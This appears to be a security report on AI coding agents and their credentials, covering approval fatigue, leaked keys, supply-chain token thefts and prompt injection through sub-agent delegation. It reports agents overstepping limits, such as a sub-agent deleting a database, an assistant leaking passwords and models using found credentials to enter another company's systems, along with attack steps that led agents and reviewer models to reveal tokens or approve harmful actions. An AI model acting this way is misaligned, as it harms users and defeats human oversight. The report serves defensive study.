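Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. The first also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, so they do refuse things when they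 have a reason to read closely.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and low stakes alone wouldn't explain it.

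Many users turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and prompts that didn't explain a command's effect contributed to 31. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that choosing "always allow" also widens what the agent can do later, which is easy to forget.

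Better prompts help to a limited extent. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
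| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last version of the prompt would state that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. This version did better than the full log, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with it, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably be less alert at work, where nearly all requests are safe. This prompt, the best one tested, also took twice as long to answer as the simplest. Few people would keep this up at 100 prompts a day, which would take about 55 minutes instead of 27.

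Letting users write their own permission rules doesn't necessarily reduce the number of unrequested actions an agent takes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the rules sent to them for approval.

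People in the second group didn't see the actions they had already allowed or forbidden, so the two percentages aren't perfectly comparable. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Even among people who approved each action separately, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. It is harder to see why 17 of the 23 people whose rule was to be asked about private data let the assistant read private messages.

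Anthropic now uses a second model in place of most permission prompts in Claude Code. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In earlier tests on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, it missed 17%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. The second model does better than a tired user, but authorisation still depends on a model's judgement, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

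The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Changing a payout account is a good candidate for approval. A shop might do it once in several years, so approving the prompt would not become a habit, and whoever receives it has time to phone the finance department on a known number before agreeing.

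## Exposed keys and tokens

A check such as ScopeGate covers only the calls that pass through it. An attacker who gets the credential used for those calls can contact the payment company or the customer database while bypassing the model, the approval prompts and the policy.

Switching off a hijacked agent stops the attacker, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a credential. GitLost worked only through GitHub's agent, so switching off the workflow would have ended the attack. A thief with a long-lived token for the same private repositories could still read them months later from another computer. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that a sign-in with a stolen credential looks like normal application activity, so alarms for failed logins don't go off.

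Attackers can also hijack an agent to steal credentials. The model in Maria's agent never saw her credential, because the agent software attached it afterwards, so no instruction in the report could have made the model repeat it. But the software may still send a credential to the wrong place. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, describes a flaw in an MCP server for one of its messaging services. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the server send its login details or OAuth token to an address the attacker controlled. AWS fixed the flaw in version 2.0.24.

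An agent's credentials are even more exposed if the agent can read files or run commands on the machine where they are stored, because the model can open them like any other text.

### Where agents' credentials sit

| Place | How a credential gets there | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) | A developer or build system sets them so that programs can log in | Programs that the agent starts may receive a copy |
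| Configuration files | Users paste in keys, or the agent software saves a command that contains one | Someone publishes the project with the file inside |
| Shell history and temporary files | Someone types a password into a command, or a script writes a key to disk | Another program on the machine reads them |
| Logs and printed output | A script prints a key to help its developer find a bug | The agent software passes the output to the model |
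| Agent memory and saved transcripts | A user gives the agent a password in chat | The agent repeats it in a later session, or someone publishes the files |
| The context window (the text the model is working from) | The agent opens a file that contains a key | The text goes to the model's provider, and an injected instruction can make the model send it elsewhere |

Protecting one route to a credential may leave another open. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code for GitHub workflows could remove credentials from the environment of its shell commands, but its file-reading tool lacked this protection. The tool could open a system file that lists the environment variables, including the workflow's Anthropic key. An outsider could therefore write an issue or comment that led the agent to expose the key.

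Approval prompts have created another store of credentials. When a user tells Claude Code "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. They exposed 2,539 secrets (passwords, keys and other credentials) in about 2% of the repositories. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of GitHub by adding it to a list of files to ignore, but that list stays on the developer's machine when the project is shared. Scanners often miss these secrets because they look for the distinctive formats of known keys, and a password in a command can be any word.

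According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 published software packages and found the same file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained live credentials.

Some agents store all their credentials in one place. According to Auth0, OpenClaw keeps a token for each connected service in a single file that every skill can read. (A skill is an add-on containing instructions and often scripts.) A skill installed to check a calendar can therefore also read the GitHub token.

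Researchers disagree about how often skills leak credentials through printed output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace and found that 520 leaked credentials, 437 of them by accident. Most of the accidental leaks came from debugging messages. Such a message is fairly harmless on a developer's own screen, but agent software adds it to the model's input, where a later question or injected instruction can retrieve it. They found this type of leak in 352 skills, about 2% of those examined.

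In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched all 48,682 skills on another marketplace for printed credentials and confirmed only 22 leaks, or 0.05%. They counted a case only if a genuine secret reached the output, and rejected about 95% of the cases their software had flagged. Their scan covered only some programming languages, so 22 is a minimum. Chen and colleagues' figure is also more than a count of software alerts, because they ran the skills with fake credentials and had three people review the results. The marketplaces and definitions differ too much to give a single rate, but the risk from installing one ordinary skill is probably small.

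An agent can also leak credentials without an attacker or a badly written skill. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. According to its own output, the assistant also leaked production passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across 10 sessions.

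### Two flaws in coding assistants

In two cases disclosed in 2026, opening somebody else's project was enough to put a developer's credentials at risk. Both attacks exploited flaws in the ordinary software around the model, so they didn't need to manipulate the model itself.

Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point found a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852. A project can include a settings file so that everyone working on it uses Claude Code in the same way. One of the settings was the internet address where Claude Code sends its requests, and each request carries the developer's Anthropic API key (a credential that lets software use a paid service). *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) explains that an attacker could publish a project with a different address in that file. Claude Code would start sending requests there before the developer had answered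 the prompt asking whether to trust the project.

A thief could have used the stolen key to run up charges on the victim's account and open files that colleagues had uploaded to the same shared workspace. Anthropic's system blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers used a key to ask Claude for a copy, then downloaded it. They could also delete files. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which seems low for a flaw that could expose a whole team's files.

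Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025 and, according to its timeline, Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. The Hacker News dates the corrected version, 2.0.65, to January 2026. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the project. Check Point published the details on 25 February 2026.

CVE-2026-12957 is a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, explains in *MCP Auto-Execution* that a project could contain a file listing MCP servers for the assistant to start. Starting a server means running a command on the developer's machine. When a developer opened the project and activated the assistant, it ran whatever commands the file contained, and the new processes inherited all the developer's environment variables. For someone logged in to Amazon's cloud, these variables typically include working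 credentials.

Wiz showed that such a process could look up which cloud account the developer was using and send the answer to an outside server, which proved that the credentials worked. A real attacker could have sent the credentials instead, or used them to create a new account.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, Amazon released a fix on 12 May, and Wiz published its findings on 26 June. Wiz says the assistant didn't check whether the user trusted the project, but Amazon's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (AWS, 2026), says the attack works only if the user agrees to trust the project when prompted. Even if Amazon is right, a developer who agreed might not have expected the project to start programs with access to a cloud account.

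The assistant now asks before starting a server that a project has listed. Neither company mentions changing what the server inherits once the user approves it. Wiz recommends giving each new process only the environment variables it needs, which would also protect a developer who approves a server they should have rejected.

### Agents that reveal their own credentials

In *Phishing the agent*, Jeremy Kirk and Aidan Daly of Okta (2026) tested whether people could persuade OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to reveal credentials. They assumed that the owner had given the agent access to the whole computer, including Apple's password store, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to instruct it.

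1. The attacker asked the agent to fetch an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be unsafe. The agent approved of this caution and displayed the token in a window on the computer instead.
2. The attacker reset the agent, which erased its record of the conversation.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent no longer had any record that the token was on the screen, and sent the picture to the Telegram chat.

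The attacker in this test already controlled the agent and could have used it to read files or run commands. The theft made that access last longer. Even if the owner recovered the Telegram account the next day, the attacker would still have a refresh token, which an application uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again.

In another test, with no attacker involved, Kirk and Daly told an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent entered all its stored passwords, keys and tokens in the email address box. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, which few companies would choose for work involving passwords.

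Kirk and Daly describe individual tests and give no success rates, so their results show that these leaks are possible but not how common they are. Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious afterwards. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says that tricking an agent takes long, slow work. Organisations can follow Okta's advice to give agents less access without buying its software. Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends running OpenClaw only in an isolated environment, with credentials created for that purpose.

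An attacker has already stolen a key by asking an agent for it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes how one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. The control page was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in AI-written code silently turned the login check off, leaving the page open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and installed a separate login key for the server so they could return.

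The attacker used the API key for three weeks and spent credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that would have revealed the misuse and no natural limit on spending. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, because large tests of models produce both.

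METR believes that the attacker got no sensitive information. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, so the stolen key worked only for publicly available models. The attacker used a great deal of credit, but the researcher's limited access prevented a much more serious breach.

Criminals have good reason to look for such keys. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 secrets, and that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in October and November in which attackers' agents stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked, and used them to pay for the models that searched for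 more keys.

### How many credentials are exposed

The most quoted counts of leaked credentials come from GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub and sells software for finding and managing secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 42.7% in the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.427).

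GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. It verified that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. Some of the rest may have worked too, because GitGuardian can't automatically check many kinds of credential. Secrets end up in these files partly because popular setup guides tell users to put keys there. The MCP total is small compared with 28.65 million, but the working credentials include database logins, and one of those can expose every customer record.

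During 2025, 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the difference, since developers decide what to publish and can ignore warnings. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other people's for much of the year, which gave each one more chances to include a secret. By December 2025, its rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without it.

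GitGuardian's point about human responsibility is reasonable for a key that a developer pasted into the code. It is less convincing for the settings files that Apiiro found, because Claude Code itself had saved the passwords there and developers may never have looked at those files. Cybernews reports that Claude co-authored the relevant commit in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

GitGuardian's most worrying figure concerns old leaks. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. The online summary, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), gives the share still valid for each year's leaks:

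| Year of leak | Still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |

If each year's leaks followed the same course, owners would revoke about a quarter of their leaked secrets fairly soon and almost none after that, so a secret that still works after a year would probably still work a year later. GitGuardian benefits from alarming numbers, and some of these secrets open only test systems. But its result comes from retesting the credentials, which is much stronger evidence than security staff's estimates of how quickly they respond.

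### What expiry and revocation change

A leaked key still works after someone deletes it from a file. Git, the system that records changes to code, keeps earlier versions, and other people may have copied the project. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. In a test that Help Net Security describes, GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a mock repository, and an attack agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated. One of the eight was a key deleted in the commit right after the one that added it.

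To make a leaked credential useless, either its owner has to revoke it, meaning tell the service to stop accepting it, or it has to expire. The time a thief has is the shorter of two periods:

time available = the smaller of (time until expiry, time until revocation)

A stolen key that never expires works until someone notices the theft and revokes it. At METR, that took about three weeks, or 504 hours, at an average cost of nearly $1,200 an hour. At that rate, a thief who copied a single one-hour token could have spent at most $1,200. A thief who knew the token would soon expire might have spent faster, so a spending limit would still have helped.

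| What the thief does | One-hour token | Key that never expires |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it in a year-old log | Can't use it | Can use it unless someone has revoked it |
| Steals it and uses it at once | Has up to an hour | Has until someone notices and revokes it |
| Uses it to create another account | Keeps the new account after the token expires | Keeps the new account after the key is revoked |
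| Still controls the agent's machine | Can take the next token too | Can take the replacement key too |

Giving credentials a short lifetime works best against old leaked copies. If every credential in GitGuardian's 2022 sample had expired after an hour, none would have worked in 2026, even if nobody had noticed the leak.

A short token lifetime does much less against a fast attacker. Help Net Security describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an attacker's agent searched GitHub, found a leaked application secret, signed in to the owner's cloud account and began taking data out of its store of keys within five minutes. Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. A token valid for an hour would have given the agent enough time, so the permissions behind a short-lived token still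 need to be narrow.

Hourly token expiry would not have stopped METR's attacker, who had installed a login key on the server and could have taken each new token until METR shut the server down. METR also replaced every credential on the server and revoked all of the researcher's access. It has since shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and added spending alerts where it could.

An agent that works all day on one-hour tokens needs a way to get new ones. If it uses a permanent secret or a refresh token stored on the same machine, a thief can take that instead, as Okta's test showed. The agent's exposure then depends on the longest-lived credential the thief can reach. According to Biometric Update, NIST advises that a service should issue credentials when agents need them, for one intended recipient and only for as long as necessary, which addresses part of this problem. NIST objects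 to static keys because they don't prove who is presenting them.

Revoking a long-lived key can also be disruptive, which helps explain why so many old ones still work. GitGuardian examined data that malicious software had stolen from 6,943 developers' computers and build machines, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A company that revokes a key has to replace it everywhere a program uses it. If two agents and a nightly script share a service account, revoking its key stops all three, and the company may not know about the script until it fails. Software that collects a new token every hour avoids most of this problem because it already replaces its credential routinely.

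## How a compromise spreads between connected services and agents

An attacker who steals the credential for one account may be able to use that account to get into others. A mailbox, for example, receives password-reset messages, and one agent may be able to give instructions to another that has wider permissions. The attacker can follow such connections from a minor system to an important one.

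### From one OAuth grant to other systems

Suppose Maria tries an AI tool that drafts presentations. She signs up with her work account and grants every permission requested, including access to her mail and files.

1. The tool's supplier stores an OAuth token that lets its agents read her mail and files.
2. An attacker breaks into the supplier and copies the token. The mail service accepts it without asking for Maria's password or login code, because she has already given her consent.
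3. The attacker searches her mail and files for passwords and keys that colleagues have sent or saved.
4. If the password for some other service isn't there, the attacker asks that service for a password reset or a magic link (a link that signs in whoever opens it) and reads the message in Maria's inbox.
5. The attacker signs in to that service as Maria and looks for more credentials.

The consent screen listed only mail and files, but even read-only access to the mailbox can expose every service that lets people back in by email. Step 4 fails if the other service also requires something that doesn't pass through the mailbox, such as a code from an app on Maria's phone.

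*The modern attack chain*, published by Help Net Security, argues that attackers used to start with a deceptive email, but some now start with a stolen token and then reach the mailbox. It says that such a token keeps working after the user changes their password, and that few security teams would notice it in use. The author works for Material, which sells protection for Google Workspace (Google's mail and file storage for companies).

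The article adds that an agent could take the same route without an attacker, by finding a password in an email thread and using it to finish a task. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, when they used credentials they had found to enter another company's systems.

### Tokens stolen from a supplier

The precedent is the 2025 theft from Drift, a chat product for sales teams made by Salesloft. In remarks published by SecurityBrief UK, Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, says attackers stole OAuth tokens from the supplier and used its trusted connections to enter hundreds of customers' systems. He says they needed only the tokens, so they had no reason to hijack an agent.

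Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had a similar breach in 2026 that started at Context.ai, a small AI company. According to Trend Micro, malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai around February. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that it stopped the intrusion, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the environment down. The shutdown also ended AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents could act in users' other applications.

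Context.ai learned in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the environment could not cancel copied tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All".

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables that customers had stored for their applications but not marked as sensitive. Marking a variable as sensitive prevents anyone from reading it back later. Vercel calls the unmarked variables "non-sensitive", but tells customers to treat any keys, tokens and database passwords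 among them as exposed.

The agents mattered because Context.ai held the tokens on their behalf. Neither company reports that anyone manipulated an agent. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings apparently let an employee grant an outside product such broad access, while Vercel stresses that the incident began at Context.ai. Both are probably right, and either company could have stopped the compromise from spreading. Vercel also warned that the breach of Context.ai's Google application might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

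Neither statement explains how control of the Google account gave access to the Vercel account. The attacker could have used a password reset, a magic link or a "sign in with Google" button.

Vercel first told a limited group of customers that they were affected, then found a few more compromised accounts when it searched its logs more widely. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

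### Composio's monitoring agent

Composio sells connectors that let agents use applications such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack, so it stores credentials for a great many other companies' users. Composio (2026) explains how an attacker reached some of them in May:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, and eventually gained a foothold in an internal agentic tool. This tool monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported connectors that had failed.
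2. Through that tool, the attacker obtained higher access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. The attacker then registered malicious tools in the environment where Composio runs tools for its customers, and ended up able to run any code there.

The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections and 41 others, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts this at 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a store of 5,241 customer API keys. Composio revoked those keys, then deleted every customer key created before the night of 22 May because it didn't know how many others had leaked. Even customers who had lost nothing had to replace their keys to keep their products running.

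The attacker also used Composio employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to other internal systems by magic link. Composio confirmed in a statement that the attacker moved from mailbox tokens to other systems, but it remains uncertain whether the same happened at Vercel.

Cleaning up was difficult because Composio doesn't control the services its connectors reach. Deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the token at GitHub or Google. Composio said the connections it couldn't revoke made up less than 5% of the total, but 5% of 1.7 million would be 85,000. It contacted more than 50 other companies, including OpenAI and Shopify, so that they could cancel credentials themselves.

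Unlike the Vercel attacker, this attacker took over an agentic tool. Composio hasn't said whether the attacker manipulated the tool's model with injected text or exploited an ordinary flaw in the software around it. Either way, the tool's connections would matter more than its intelligence. A program that reports failures has to read the status of other systems, but it doesn't need a route to the systems that change them.

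The attackers got into Vercel and Composio in different ways, and the difference affects what a company should do. Vercel could have stopped the attack it suffered by restricting the permissions its employees could grant to outside applications, but the same restriction at Composio would have left the monitoring tool just as exposed. The Material article calls the two breaches "the same attack, run twice", which is true from the point of view of a customer whose token a supplier lost.

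Composio thinks that its attacker was highly skilled and probably used advanced AI, citing the attacker's speed and knowledge of its systems. Vercel describes its attacker in similar terms but doesn't mention AI. A company that has lost its customers' credentials has an obvious reason to describe its attacker as exceptional. Composio's guess about AI is still plausible, because attackers' agents can now find and use a leaked secret within minutes.

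### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility. Binance published its first findings on 3 November. The outline below draws on The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026).

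| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team, who had searched for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned about his job and colleagues. |
| September | Posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a programming exercise to a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise. |
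| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. |
| 29 October | Deployed a container with stolen credentials, ran a malicious script and gained access to the service that signs wallet transactions. |

Nobody needed to steal the wallets' private keys, because Binance's own systems signed the transfers, which made them a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

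The attackers also used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its authority to a program. Binance stopped withdrawals, but this didn't cancel the delegation, which was recorded on the blockchain. Binance splits control of its keys among several parties to guard against theft, so no single employee could cancel the delegation quickly. Binance removed the delegation at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first batch of transfers began.

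It is unclear what the attackers did with the AI tool. In a statement quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling" and describes it as a springboard. Mynavi News notes that Binance hasn't said which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. They may have fed instructions to the tool's model, or they may have used the tool normally from an employee's logged-in computer, without having to deceive a model. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), Binance's report doesn't conclude that AI made the transfers, and no independent review was complete.

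Experts have disagreed about how much AI mattered, partly because they were discussing different uses of it. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) appeared the day after the theft, before Binance had disclosed the role of its own tool, and reported no evidence that the attackers had used AI.

Others saw the theft as part of a trend. In Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist*, the economist Eswar Prasad says that AI is helping hackers find and exploit subtle flaws in cryptocurrency systems. They also report that the analytics firm Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short period, which suggested that the thieves had automated their money laundering, though an ordinary script could do that without AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, Changpeng Zhao, who still owns shares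 in Binance, says that AI tools can scan code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could. He may well be right in general, but the attack Binance has described relied on deceiving employees and reusing their credentials.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool to be the new element of the hack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. He says the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission, needed no language model.

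Segal's description fits the published facts best. But the theft might have succeeded without the AI tool, since an intruder on one engineer's computer may have other ways to reach a colleague's. The token on the second computer would have been dangerous however the attackers got there. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it considers the tool's access part of the problem.

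### How a file's text becomes the user's request

Agents can also pass a compromise to one another. Many coding agents delegate part of a job to a sub-agent, another run of a model with its own input. The main agent writes the task, and the agent software starts the sub-agent.

Models rely on labels to tell a user's message from a tool's output, which they learn to trust less. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, showed that the agent software can apply the wrong label when one agent delegates to another:

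1. The main agent opens a file that an outsider wrote. The text arrives labelled as tool output, so the model treats its instructions with suspicion.
2. The text leads the main agent to delegate a task.
3. The software gives the task to the sub-agent as a user message. Nothing in the sub-agent's input shows that the task came from a file.
4. The sub-agent carries out the task as it would a request from its user.

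In a typical prompt injection, the model gives a file's text more authority than its label allows. In the sub-agent's case, the label itself is wrong, so the sub-agent will do what the attacker wants even if it follows labels perfectly. Training models to respect labels better would therefore protect the main agent but not the sub-agent.

In one comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, read a request in a file to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. A sub-agent running the same model started the server when it received the same request through delegation.

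He et al. tested six coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode) on 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. Three older injection methods achieved none of the objectives on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi and one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, but did better on Gemini CLI. Attacks through delegation achieved all 13 on all six agents, with up to ten attempts at each. The success rate per attempt ranged from about a third on Claude Code to 100% on Codex.

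Claude Code's lower rate came entirely from the main agent, which delegated the task in about 13 of 41 attempts. The sub-agent carried out the attack every time the task was delegated. In one case it ran a script that deleted a database, and only then warned the user and asked whether they had intended this.

The comparison with older methods probably exaggerates the label's effect, because He and colleagues adapted their wording to the models, while the older attacks followed fixed designs. Newer models may also be more careful about what they delegate. But the Codex example is hard to explain without the label's effect, and a more careful main agent would not correct the labelling error.

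Three of the coding agents can use a second model to approve or block commands. These reviewers blocked all the older attacks but let the delegated attacks achieve all 13 objectives. In one run, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing. Anthropic's reviewer usually failed in the same way, and after a delegation the record it reads appears to show the user's consent.

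Text can gain authority through storage as well as delegation. Some agents can schedule a task for later or keep a goal between turns, and the software then returns the stored text as a user message. He et al. tested four such features, and attacks through each achieved all 13 objectives. Because the harmful action may come long after the agent read the file containing the attack, an investigator may struggle to connect the two.

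An attacker can also target a sub-agent's standing instructions, which rank above the user's messages and remain in force after the session ends. Claude Code refused every time these instructions described the harm openly, while the other agents complied in many cases. But all six agents, including Claude Code, achieved every objective when the harmful part was hidden in a separate file. Claude Code's refusals therefore depended on the harm being visible in the instructions.

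The obvious fix is for the software to record where text came from and show this to the sub-agent and the reviewer. This is easy if the main agent copies a sentence from a file, but much harder if it mixes the file's contents with the user's request and writes the task in its own words. If the software labels every such task as untrusted, sub-agents may refuse ordinary work, but if it labels them as the user's, the flaw remains.

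### What a chain of agents can't prove

A system at the end of the chain can ignore labels and check only the credential. But if one agent has called another, the credential may not show whose authority is behind the request. Dantuluri and Sundi examined what current protocols prove in this situation. The table applies their findings on MCP to a database that receives a call from agent B after agent A has asked B for help.

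| What the database needs to know | Do MCP's authorisation rules establish it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the token is for this database | Yes, because each token names the server it is for |
| Whether the token is still valid | Partly, through short lifetimes and revocation |
| Which person's request started the chain | No |
| Whether agent A really asked agent B to do this | No |
| Whether B has only the authority that A passed on | No |

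Two of their comparisons conflict on whether MCP supports revocation, key replacement and audit. In both, MCP has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The last three rows of the table are based on the written description of what MCP lacks.

Other standards fill some of the gaps. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange can record that one party is acting for another, and some signed tokens let each holder narrow the permissions before passing them on. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these features for agents that call other agents.

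### A read-only user and two agents

Maria's colleague is allowed to read customer records but not change them. He asks agent A to check record 4417 and correct the phone number. Agent A plans the work and calls agent B, which maintains the records and can write to them. Agent B then calls the database, so the request makes three hops in all.

Suppose the database holds 1,000 records, each of which an agent can read or change, so there are 2,000 possible actions. The company could handle authority in two ways:

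- **Passed whole:** the agents use one shared credential that allows all 2,000 actions, and A hands it to B unchanged.
- **Only reduced:** each hop can pass on some or all of the authority it received, but can't add to it.

In the second arrangement, the authority after each hop is the overlap (∩) between what the sender had and what the sender grants:

authority after the hop = authority before the hop ∩ authority granted

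| Hop | Passed whole | Only reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague to agent A | 2,000 actions | The colleague's 1,000 reads |
| Agent A to agent B | 2,000 actions | Read record 4417 |
| Agent B asks the database to change the phone number | The database accepts, and its log names the shared account | The database refuses, because the authority behind the request doesn't include changes |

If the agents pass on their full authority, the colleague can change a record he has no permission to change, even though no component has malfunctioned. If each agent can only narrow the authority it receives, the database refuses the change, because it checks the authority that came with the request rather than B's own permission to write. If Maria had made the request, A could have passed on permission to read and change record 4417, and the database would have accepted the correction.

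At the first hop in the table, A received permission to read all 1,000 records for a task that involves only one. Even so, no later hop could turn that read permission into write permission. This rule can therefore give a company some protection before the company works out exactly what each task needs.

The rule also limits what an attacker who controls the text can do. Suppose a file contains an instruction to change every billing address, and A passes it to B as if the colleague had written it. B could change all 1,000 records with the shared credential but none with reduced authority, however convincing the request looked.

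Reduction would have helped less in the tests by He and colleagues. A coding agent often runs with all of its user's permissions, and those permissions are enough to steal a key or delete a local database. A sub-agent would have been harmless only if the main agent had started with fewer permissions or had passed on only some of them.

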